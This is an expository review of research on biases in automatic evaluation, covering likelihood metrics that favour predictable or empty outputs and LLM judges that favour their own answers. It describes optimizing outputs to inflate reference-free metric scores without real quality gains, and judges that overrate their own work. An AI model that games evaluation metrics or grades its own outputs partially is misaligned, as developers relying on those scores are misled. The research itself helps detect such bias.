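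He et al. found no such problem when they tried frequent phrases in translation and summarization, probably because random phrases fit the input badly. Translation models have a different weakness. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search procedure that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. For a stronger model, 25.8% were. With the first model, beam search scored 30.3 BLEU and exact search only 2.1, because beam search usually missed the most probable translation.

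Much of this comes from adding up log-probabilities. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 1.2%. An empty translation scores higher if the model gives a 2% probability to stopping at once. Dividing by length removes most of the problem. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run exact search with length normalisation, it produced translations of normal length with a BLEU score of 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They concluded that dividing by length does not fix the underlying fault, but the remaining gap in BLEU is small. Empty and truncated texts are therefore mainly a problem for metrics that add up log-probabilities without dividing by length.

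Yoshida (2023) argues in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model could have a degenerate most probable text. Suppose 1% of the translations in a training set are blank by mistake, and the good translations of a sentence are spread over thousands of wordings, each with a probability below 1%. The blank is then the most probable translation, even though good translations have 99% of the total probability. Yoshida found that the most probable texts of a given length were more fluent and relevant than the most probable texts overall. The worst degenerate texts may therefore be rare when a metric is used to compare ordinary, full-length outputs, unless a developer searches for texts that score well on it.

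### Searching for high scores

Deutsch and colleagues carried out such a search for three reference-free metrics, of which only Prism-src is a likelihood metric. COMET-QE is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. QuestEval generates questions from an article and from its summary, then checks whether each text answers the other's questions. The test data came from the 2019 WMT translation competition and two collections of news summaries with human ratings.

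For Prism-src, they ran beam search with the metric's own model. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most. COMET-QE can't generate text, so they took candidate translations from a strong model and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score, a method called reranking.

Each method produced the highest-scoring output for its metric in every language pair and dataset tested. In German-to-English translation, reranking achieved a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry. Reference-based metrics did not show a matching gain in quality and often rated the optimized texts as average or worse. On one dataset, the summaries optimized for QuestEval had some of the lowest scores on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human reference.

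No people rated these outputs, because a fair comparison would have required rating all the competing systems again. Reference-based metrics are an imperfect substitute, and ROUGE in particular undervalues good summaries that use different words from the reference. But the experiment shows that the scores can rise a long way without other metrics improving. The organizers of WMT still have to allow for this. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic rankings might be biased towards systems that rerank their outputs, and said that human evaluation would replace the results.

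The human references also scored poorly. In German to English, only one competition system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translation, and nearly all the summarization systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE showed less of this tendency, and Deutsch and colleagues suggest that its training explains the difference. Prism-src was trained on the same kind of data as the systems it grades, so it probably favours the kind of text they produce. COMET-QE was trained on people's ratings, including some of human translations, so it could learn what distinguishes good human work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the reranking experiment shows that training on human ratings does not make a metric hard to exploit.

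### Does resemblance distort rankings?

Deutsch and colleagues then tested whether a metric's scores simply measure resemblance to its own best output. They used the texts found by their searches as pseudo-references, in place of human references. With a reference-based metric, they measured how similar each system's output was to the pseudo-references, then compared this similarity with the system's original, reference-free score. The average Pearson correlation between the two was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval.

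These figures come from the similarity measures that worked best. The average correlation for Prism-src fell to 0.85 with BLEU, and one combination of similarity measure and search method for QuestEval averaged only 0.49. Still, most of the correlations were high, so grading with one of these metrics is often close to grading against a machine-written reference text.

An unbiased metric could also produce a high correlation, however. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another, so a better system's output will usually be closer to any decent pseudo-reference. To show that the grades are unfair, one would need to find systems that the metric ranks higher than people do because their output resembles its model's.

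Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, had looked for such systems a year earlier and found no clear sign of them. They used a version of Prism-src enlarged to 1.8 billion parameters. For each of several language pairs, they identified the competition systems whose translations were most and least similar to Prism-src's own, then compared the metric's ranking of those systems with the human ranking. The metric ranked both kinds sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas a bias towards similar translations should have placed the most similar system too high and the least similar too low.

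Deutsch and colleagues replied that the bias exists and that Agrawal and colleagues had only failed to find an effect on the rankings. Both results can be true. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that a model would prefer its own output and asked how different another system had to be for the model to grade it fairly. Their model was trained on many languages at once, and for most language pairs its translations differed more from the competitors' translations than those differed from one another, so perhaps no competitor was similar enough to benefit. The test also covered only two systems per language pair. It provides some evidence that a scoring model can be fair to systems unlike itself, but very little that it can be fair to systems that share its underlying model.

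Their other results count against a stronger claim by Deutsch and colleagues, that a metric will mislead when the systems it scores are better than its own model. The enlarged Prism-src was only a middling translator by BLEU, but it still ranked many stronger systems correctly. Human raters found a significant difference in quality within 885 pairs of systems. Prism-src found a significant difference in the same direction in 88% of these pairs, compared with 87% for BLEU, which uses reference translations. But it also found a significant difference in the wrong direction more often, in 61 pairs compared with 37 for BLEU.

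### When writer and scorer share a model

He et al. tested the case that Agrawal et al. could not. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, had each write continuations, and measured the perplexity of those continuations under the original GPT-2 models. They also used OPT-2.7B, a larger model from a different family. Lower perplexity is better.

| Writer | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7B |
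|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

Each GPT-2 model gave the best score to text from a GPT-2 model of its own size. For GPT-2 large, that ranking may be correct, since larger models usually write better and OPT-2.7B also scored the large model's text best. But GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium each scored text from their own size above the large model's. These two results are good evidence of self-preference if the larger models wrote better text, which He and colleagues assumed without collecting human ratings.

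They repeated the test with summaries, using BARTScore's source-to-text direction with two sizes of BART and two of T5, another general-purpose model. Again, each of the four models gave its own summaries the highest average score. T5-base, for example, gave its own summaries an average of −0.226 and no other model's more than −0.331. They also reported a much weaker preference for summaries from other sizes of the same model. T5-base scored summaries from T5-small at −0.331, only slightly above the −0.335 it gave those from BART-base. They found less bias in a version of BARTScore that compares summaries with human references.

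Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, ran a larger version of this experiment with 20 evaluators: six based on BARTScore, seven on T5Score, six on GPTScore and one on a model from Cohere. The underlying models also wrote the summaries, for 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 500 from XSum. Some of the models had no training in summarization, and others had been trained to summarize on one of the two datasets.

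Evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own model, especially when the writer and evaluator had the same size and training. The pattern was clearer when evaluators compared summaries with the article rather than with a human-written summary. Shared training data mattered too. T5 evaluators trained on XSum preferred summaries by a BART model trained on XSum to summaries by T5 models without that training, even for CNN/Daily Mail articles. The divergence term would predict this, since training two models on the same summaries should make their probabilities more alike.

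Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that the writer it scored highest got 1 and the writer it scored lowest got 0. This makes the evaluators comparable but hides the size of the preference, because the top writer gets 1 even if its lead was tiny.

Summary length also makes the results harder to interpret. Most evaluators based on BARTScore and GPTScore gave higher scores to longer summaries, while T5 evaluators and those trained on XSum's one-sentence summaries favoured shorter ones. BART models without summarization training wrote some of the longest summaries, so a BART evaluator could rank them highly just because they are long. GPTScore evaluators also gave BART's summaries high scores, which fits this explanation better than self-preference.

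Copying may be part of the reason. BART was pretrained to restore damaged text, so without further training it probably copies much of the article. He and colleagues list copying from the source among the faults that BARTScore's source-to-text direction fails to penalize. Liu and colleagues measured how scores varied with length but did not compare summaries of equal length, so their results can't separate the effect of copying from that of length.

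Human ratings could show whether the favored summaries were simply better, but few were available. Liu and colleagues analyzed about 100 summaries from each of two existing collections. In one, experts had rated BART's summaries 4.57 out of 5 on average and T5's 4.52. Although the experts saw almost no difference, BART evaluators favored BART and some T5 evaluators favored T5. This comes closest to a comparison at equal quality, but it covers only two model families and a small sample.

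None of the evaluators agreed strongly with the human ratings. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.55 without references and 0.49 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that self-preference contributed to the weak agreement, but say that the sample is too small and omits too many of their models to support a firm conclusion. Weak agreement could have other causes, such as insensitivity to factual errors.

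### What a reference changes

A human reference reduces the bias because p then favors text close to something a person wrote, just as the mention of Madrid made "Berlin" improbable in the Prism example. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend spending money on human references and using reference-free scores only to study how a system behaves, not to decide which system is best.

Their advice assumes that the human reference is better than the systems' output, which was reasonable for data from 2019. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined later WMT competitions in which experts had marked errors in both the references and the machine translations. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when one reference came ninth. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error,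 depending on the language pair.

A metric that scores a machine translation above the human one is therefore no longer necessarily mistaken, although "cat" is still wrong where the source means "hangover". References remain useful, since reference-based metrics were among those that agreed best with human judgments at WMT in 2025, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Because human references are expensive, the paper proposes using good machine translations instead, but warns that any bias in choosing them will carry over into every evaluation that uses them. If a likelihood metric chose the references, its preference for its own model's wording would affect those evaluations too.

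## Do judges that give verdicts in words also favour predictable text?

Likelihood metrics favour predictable text because they score text by the probability a model assigns to it. A model judge only answers a prompt, so any such preference would have to come from the model itself.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, expected judges to favour predictable text because language models are trained to maximise the probability of their training text. This preference could be harmful because two sentences with the same meaning can differ in probability just through word order or sentence structure.

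Tutone and colleagues found that people also rate predictable text slightly higher. A useful test therefore needs human ratings of the same texts, to show whether the judge's ratings depend on predictability more than people's do.

### GPT-4's ratings of news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, made this comparison with SummEval, which contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Experts had rated every summary for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 do the same. They then grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group. They also did this for the articles behind the summaries. The results for coherence were:

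| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity (GPT-4's ratings) | Summary perplexity (experts' ratings) | Article perplexity (GPT-4's ratings) | Article perplexity (experts' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7.03 | none | 7.21 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts gave slightly higher ratings to predictable summaries, but the trend in GPT-4's ratings was much steeper. The pattern for relevance was similar. For fluency, GPT-4 and the experts differed little. Average perplexity fell from 7.45 at a rating of 2 to 6.01 at a rating of 5 for GPT-4, and from 7.71 to 6.39 for the experts.

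GPT-4's coherence ratings also followed the perplexity of the article being summarized, while the experts' ratings did not. This is harder to defend as a judgment of quality, because the summary's writer doesn't choose the article's wording. If predictable articles were easier to summarize well, the experts' ratings should have shown the same trend.

Stureborg and colleagues call this "familiarity bias", after the finding in psychology that people like things simply because they have seen them before. The bias can't be self-preference in the strict sense, because SummEval is older than GPT-4 and so contains none of its writing.

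The table may exaggerate the difference between GPT-4 and the experts. A rater who gives very few 5s usually has a more extreme group of 5s than a rater who gives many, even if both rank the summaries identically. At least for factual consistency, the experts mostly gave 4s and 5s, while GPT-4 often gave lower scores.

The perplexities are also imperfect. Stureborg and colleagues didn't have access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they used those of the older text-davinci-003. They also calculated the perplexity of each summary on its own, without the article. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) explain in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that scoring text this way tends to give short texts higher perplexities. The first few tokens are hard to predict because the model doesn't yet know what the text is about, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. One of their models wrote a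 one-word story, "Silence", which had a perplexity of almost 500. If GPT-4 preferred longer summaries, it could therefore appear to prefer predictable ones.

### BiasScore

Ohi and colleagues proposed a single number for likelihood bias, which they call BiasScore. For each text they calculate its log-likelihood, given the input and a description of the task. They rescale the judge's ratings and the human ratings to have the same mean and range, then subtract one from the other:

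excess = judge's rating − human rating

BiasScore = Spearman correlation between log-likelihood and excess

Suppose three texts have log-likelihoods of −10, −20 and −30. The judge rates the first text one point higher than people do, agrees with them on the second, and rates the third text one point lower. The ranking by log-likelihood matches the ranking by excess, so the BiasScore is 1. It would still be 1 if the judge were off by only a tenth of a point, because a rank correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is. A score of zero means no likelihood bias, and a negative score means that the judge underrates predictable text.

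A poor judge can have a BiasScore near zero. Ohi and colleagues point out that a judge that rated at random would show no bias. Its score would fall somewhat below zero, though, if people preferred predictable text, since the random ratings would lack that preference.

They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns structured facts into English sentences. People had rated 2,846 of these outputs on five qualities. In grammar correction, people had rated 4,221 corrected sentences for grammar and fluency. Both judges gave weighted ratings, as in G-Eval, after seeing eight examples with human ratings. The table shows their BiasScores with randomly chosen examples and with examples chosen to reduce the bias.

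| Task and quality | GPT-3.5, random examples | GPT-3.5, chosen examples | Llama-2-13B, random examples | Llama-2-13B, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text: text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data-to-text: relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data-to-text: fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Data-to-text: correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Data-to-text: coverage of the data | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
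| **Data-to-text: overall** | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Grammar correction: grammar | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction: fluency | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| **Grammar correction: overall** | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With random examples, every BiasScore was positive. In data-to-text, both judges were more biased on relevance than on fluency, as GPT-4 was on news summaries. Ohi and colleagues suggest that this is because fluency depends only on the text, so the text's likelihood is reasonable evidence of it. Relevance also depends on the input, and a sentence can be predictable while leaving out half the facts. But the highest BiasScore in the table is for grammar, which, like fluency, depends only on the text. Ohi and colleagues left grammar correction out of this comparison because both qualities judged in that task depend only on the text.

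Length may account for some of the bias. The formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole text, not the average per token, so a judge that rated long outputs lower than people did would get a positive BiasScore even if predictability had no effect on its ratings.

GPT-3.5's likelihoods were not available either, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama-2-13B's for both judges. Oddly, GPT-3.5 showed more bias by this measure than Llama-2-13B itself. This suggests that GPT-3.5 favors text that is predictable to language models in general, or some other feature of such text, but it doesn't show a preference for text that is especially familiar to GPT-3.5.

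### Correcting the judge with its own mistakes

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues looked for the texts that showed it most clearly. They rescaled log-likelihood and excess so that each had a mean of zero and ranged from −1 to 1, then calculated:

bias of one text = | log-likelihood + excess |

This number is large when the judge overrated a predictable text or underrated an unpredictable one. They put the eight texts with the highest values into the judge's prompt, with the human ratings in place of the judge's own. The judge saw eight examples in either case, so any change should come from the choice of examples.

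The method worked well for Llama-2-13B on data-to-text, where the overall BiasScore fell from 0.17 to 0.02. GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, and its BiasScore for fluency rose slightly. GPT-3.5 may have improved less because Llama-2-13B's likelihoods determined which examples it saw. On grammar correction, neither judge's overall BiasScore changed significantly.

Agreement with humans also improved. In data-to-text, GPT-3.5's overall correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and Llama-2-13B's from 0.40 to 0.46, though only GPT-3.5's gain was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 gained the most accuracy but kept most of its bias, so the chosen examples probably also helped it in ways other than reducing bias.

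Ohi and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", which a system wrote from data about the location of MotorSport Vision. The sentence ranked 541st in likelihood out of 568 test sentences. People gave it 85 out of 100, while the judge gave it 2.46 out of 5 with random examples and 4.32 with the chosen ones. Ohi and colleagues describe its fault as a minor spacing error, but the sentence also garbles the name. The judge's original rating may have been fairer than the human one, but BiasScore counts any such disagreement as the judge's error.

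The method requires a training set with human ratings and a model whose likelihoods are accessible. It also takes up space in the prompt, which Ohi and colleagues expect to be a problem for tasks with long texts, such as summarization.

### Choosing between chatbots' answers

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested model judges on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people see two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Each judge chose between the same two answers under the MT-Bench prompt. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

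They then calculated the perplexity of both answers under the judge's own model, given the question. They sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in perplexity between answers A and B, and plotted how often the judge and people each chose A in each bin. If the judge responded to predictability only as much as people do, the two curves would match.

The judge's curve was steeper than the human one for four of the six open models in this test: two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b. StableLM showed no clear preference for predictable answers. The paper lists Dolly among the models with the preference in its text, but among the exceptions in a figure caption. Wataoka and colleagues later added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all of which reacted to perplexity more than people did.

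They also separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four models, the two curves were similar, so at a given difference in perplexity the judge was about as likely to choose another model's answer as its own. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that perplexity is the essence of self-preference. However, they had no perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of any judge on their separate measure, so their explanation remains untested on that judge.

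A judge can have a steeper curve than people do without being biased, because human votes are noisy. Suppose the more predictable answer is the better one in 70% of pairs. A judge that always recognized the better answer would choose the more predictable one 70% of the time. People who recognized the better answer 75% of the time would choose the more predictable one 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). The judge would appear biased toward predictable text only because it made fewer mistakes.

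This explanation seems unlikely for models as weak as Vicuna-7b, but it could matter for stronger judges. It also seems unlikely for GPT-4's ratings of summaries. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the same summaries repeatedly, its ratings agreed with each other less than different experts' ratings did (0.587 compared with 0.659, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Wataoka and colleagues did not hold answer length fixed. Long answers may have lower perplexity per token, and many judges prefer long answers for other reasons. Including the question when calculating perplexity reduces this confounding but may not remove it.

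### Preferences that perplexity does not explain

Translation changes how predictable an answer is without changing its meaning much. *Fairness or Fluency?* used professional translations of multiple-choice questions into 14 languages. In the main experiment, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and was told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct.

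The researchers tested whether low perplexity explained the preference. They measured the strength of a judge's preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible choices, and compared this with the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers. An answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style and counted only the tokens that carried the answer's content.

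The most detailed results are for M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model built for judging. The correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

They also fitted two regression models to the judge's preferences:

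preference = a + b × (difference in log-perplexity)

preference = a + b × (difference in log-perplexity) + (an adjustment for the language pair)

The adjustment improved the fit, so perplexity does not explain all of the language bias. The improvement was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

The researchers warn that their perplexity data may be noisy, partly because they could not check GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand. Noise would make perplexity look less important and language more important than they are. Tokenization may add to the problem, because models often split words from less common languages into many small pieces. The later pieces of a word can be easy to predict, so perplexity per token may understate how unfamiliar Yoruba is to the judge.

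However, these questions have correct answers, and a model that has learned the correct answer will give it a high probability and also, rightly, prefer it. Some of the correlation between perplexity and preference may therefore reflect correct judgement instead of bias, in which case predictability would explain even less of the preference.

The study tested GPT-5.1 for language bias, but its perplexity results come from open models. Those results also don't cover judges that reason before answering, because the prompt allowed only "1" or "2" as an answer.

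### Newer judges

Most of the judges in the 2024 experiments date from 2023. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests somewhat newer open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each pair of answers, the researchers used the judge's own probabilities to calculate the difference in average log-probability over the first 400 characters of each answer. They then estimated how this difference affected the verdict after adjusting for length, style and the general quality of the model that wrote each answer.

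A larger advantage made an answer significantly more likely to win, but the estimated effect is modest. If two answers were otherwise equal, an advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's expected share of the verdict from 50% to about 54%. Inconsistent judging may have hidden part of the effect. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and the study counted these as ties.

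However, the study adjusted for quality with one number for each model family, so it couldn't account for a particular answer being better than that model's average. Such an answer may also be more predictable, and a judge that chose it would be right. The study collected human verdicts on some pairs but didn't use them in this part of the analysis. It therefore shows that the judges favoured predictable answers, but not whether they did so more than people would have.

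The negative correlation that Tutone and colleagues found between perplexity and a judge's ratings involves stories from more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the judge gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 on six of the eleven qualities, so for those qualities the correlation can't come from differences between machine-written stories. The overall correlation could largely reflect a preference for machine-written stories over human ones.

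Nik Khah and Bahreini found much less evidence of a preference for predictable text. They had two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge 200 pairs of very short stories, using versions from successive stages of training. Each family judged only the other's stories. They estimated how much a judge's choice shifted toward a story as it became more predictable, with length held fixed.

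When asked which of two stories was better, the OLMo-2 judges leaned toward the more predictable one by about two to three percentage points in a typical pair, where one story's perplexity was about 50% higher than the other's. The Zephyr judges leaned slightly toward the less predictable one. Only the result for the untrained OLMo-2 base model was clearly different from zero.

The study mainly tested whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant adds to the preference for predictable text. This training made both families' own stories more predictable but hardly changed their preference as judges. In the pairs that differed most in predictability, the data are consistent with an increase in that preference of at most about five percentage points. The study covers only ten story prompts and has no human ratings for the pairs. The two stories in each pair also came from different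 stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories by more fully trained models.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. The researchers also asked the judges to compare stories with copies whose words had been put in random order, which makes the text very hard to predict. One version of Zephyr chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better, but chose the scrambled one 87% of the time when asked which was more creative. The prompt can evidently lead a judge to prefer less predictable text, even when that choice makes no sense.

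### Trying to change only predictability

To separate predictability from quality, Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed in how predictable they were. They used the final version of Zephyr and three methods.

Nik Khah and Bahreini first asked the model for a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories. They suggest that the model used melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may well be predictable to another language model.

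Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but it also made some of them less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The two researchers rated four of the pairs for coherence without knowing which temperature produced each story. The stories sampled at 1.0 all scored 5 out of 5, while those sampled at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4.

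The third method was to pair ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. These differences were smaller. In the four pairs that differed most, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2 for coherence, but another scored 4.5, and the researchers preferred it to its more predictable partner.

The researchers read eight pairs of stories from the second and third methods and thought the more predictable story was better in six. Neither set of stories met the minimum standard of quality they had fixed in advance, so they never showed the pairs to a judge. A judge that chose the more predictable story in those six pairs would have agreed with the researchers.

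## Do judges still favour their own answers when quality is held equal?

A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70% of the time, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

*Who Judges Matters* shows that a raw measure of family preference can be misleading because it also reflects differences in answer quality. The measure is how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than other families' answers. Across the four model families, it correlated almost perfectly with answer quality (r = 0.95). By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family's answers, which were the best in the study, by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge did not favour its own family's answers, which were the worst.

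The result changed when the researchers compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. The advantage was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human verdicts on some of the pairs did not reduce the overall effect.

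Studies of self-preference need a similar correction. They differ mainly in where they get their estimate of quality.

### Human votes

Wataoka and colleagues adapted a test from research on fairness in automated decisions. The test, called equal opportunity, would require a lending program to approve creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every group. For a judge, the two groups are its own answers and other models' answers, and human votes decide which answers deserve to win:

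bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

In the Chatbot Arena data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 0.945. They preferred the other model's answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 0.425. GPT-4's score is the difference between these rates, 0.520, the largest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had clearly positive scores. Three other judges (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) had negative scores, so by this measure they underrated their own answers.

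In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer first explains that a language model can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's goes straight to the list. People and GPT-3.5 chose the direct answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

A judge can get a high score on this measure without being biased, because human votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. They will vote for GPT-4 in 860 pairs (855 correctly and 5 by mistake) and for the other model in 140 (45 correctly and 95 by mistake). A judge that always picks the better answer would agree with the human votes in 855 of the 860 pairs and 45 of the 140, for a score of 0.994 − 0.321 = 0.673.

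That is higher than GPT-4's actual score, although the proportion of votes for GPT-4 in the example (86%) is close to the real one (88%). A score of 0.520 is therefore weak evidence of self-preference. The same error lowers the score of a model whose answers usually lose, which may explain some of the negative scores.

### A panel of other models

Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced human votes with "gold judgments", the majority verdict of three models that had not written any of the answers: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They assume that a judge's score for its own answer is the answer's quality plus a bias b. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the judge a probability of σ(δ + b) of picking its own answer. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ).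 Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference between the two:

DBG = average of [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

In practice, the DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives the same answers. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama gave them only 50.0%, so comparing Qwen's win rate with Llama's alone might suggest that Qwen was biased towards its own answers.

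Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found much higher DBG scores for small models. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct only 2.1. They suggest that larger models follow instructions and judge quality better. If so, the small model's score may reflect poor judging more than self-preference. A judge that picked winners at random would give its own answers a win rate of about 50%, and if they deserved to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points.

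The score also depends on how evenly matched the answers are. A bias of b = 1 raises the win rate from 50% to 73% if the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 98% if the judge's answer is already better by 3 on the same scale as b. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a win rate of 92.4% when the panel judged and 93.0% when it judged itself. Its DBG score of 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat answers as good as its own. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was more evenly matched with its opponent and scored 4.8 points.

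The gold judgments are not always right either. On 100 pairs of answers, the panel and human annotators produced similar overall win rates (66% and 63%) but agreed on the winner of only 74 pairs. A judge that shared the panel's mistakes would appear unbiased.

### Questions with a correct answer

A program can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so no panel is needed. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) had each of 11 models judge its own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The questions came from MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks).

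More accurate models picked their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tests. To find out whether they were right to do so, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They calculated two rates:

legitimate share = (pairs where the judge picks its own, correct answer) / (pairs where the judge picks its own answer)

harmful rate = (pairs where the judge picks its own, wrong answer) / (pairs where only the other answer is correct)

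The legitimate share on MATH500 was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two tests, it was between 81% and 89% for both models. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly favour their own answers because those answers are better.

Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Stronger models generally had a higher rate of this harmful preference on both tests.

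Both results can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. For example, a judge's answer might be the correct one in 960 of 1,000 pairs. The judge might pick its own answer in all 960, and in 34 of the 40 pairs where its answer is wrong. Its harmful rate would then be 85%, but 960 of its 994 votes for itself would be correct, a legitimate share of 96.6%. If it always picked its own answer, its legitimate share would still be 96.0%. A high legitimate share is therefore mainly evidence that a model is good at mathematics, not that it judges fairly.

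The harmful rate is more informative, but something other than self-preference could explain it. A model that made a mistake when answering a question may well make it again when judging the answers. It would then prefer the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The competing, correct answer stayed the same. Their measure is the average of:

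P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

If the question is too hard for the judge, both probabilities should be high and the difference should be near zero. Roytburg and colleagues used this measure to repeat four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen groups. For tasks without a correct answer, they used pairs in which other models had judged the answer the worse of the two. The table shows some of the results, and its third column follows from the other two.

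| Judge and test | Votes for its own wrong or worse answer | Votes for other models' wrong or worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |
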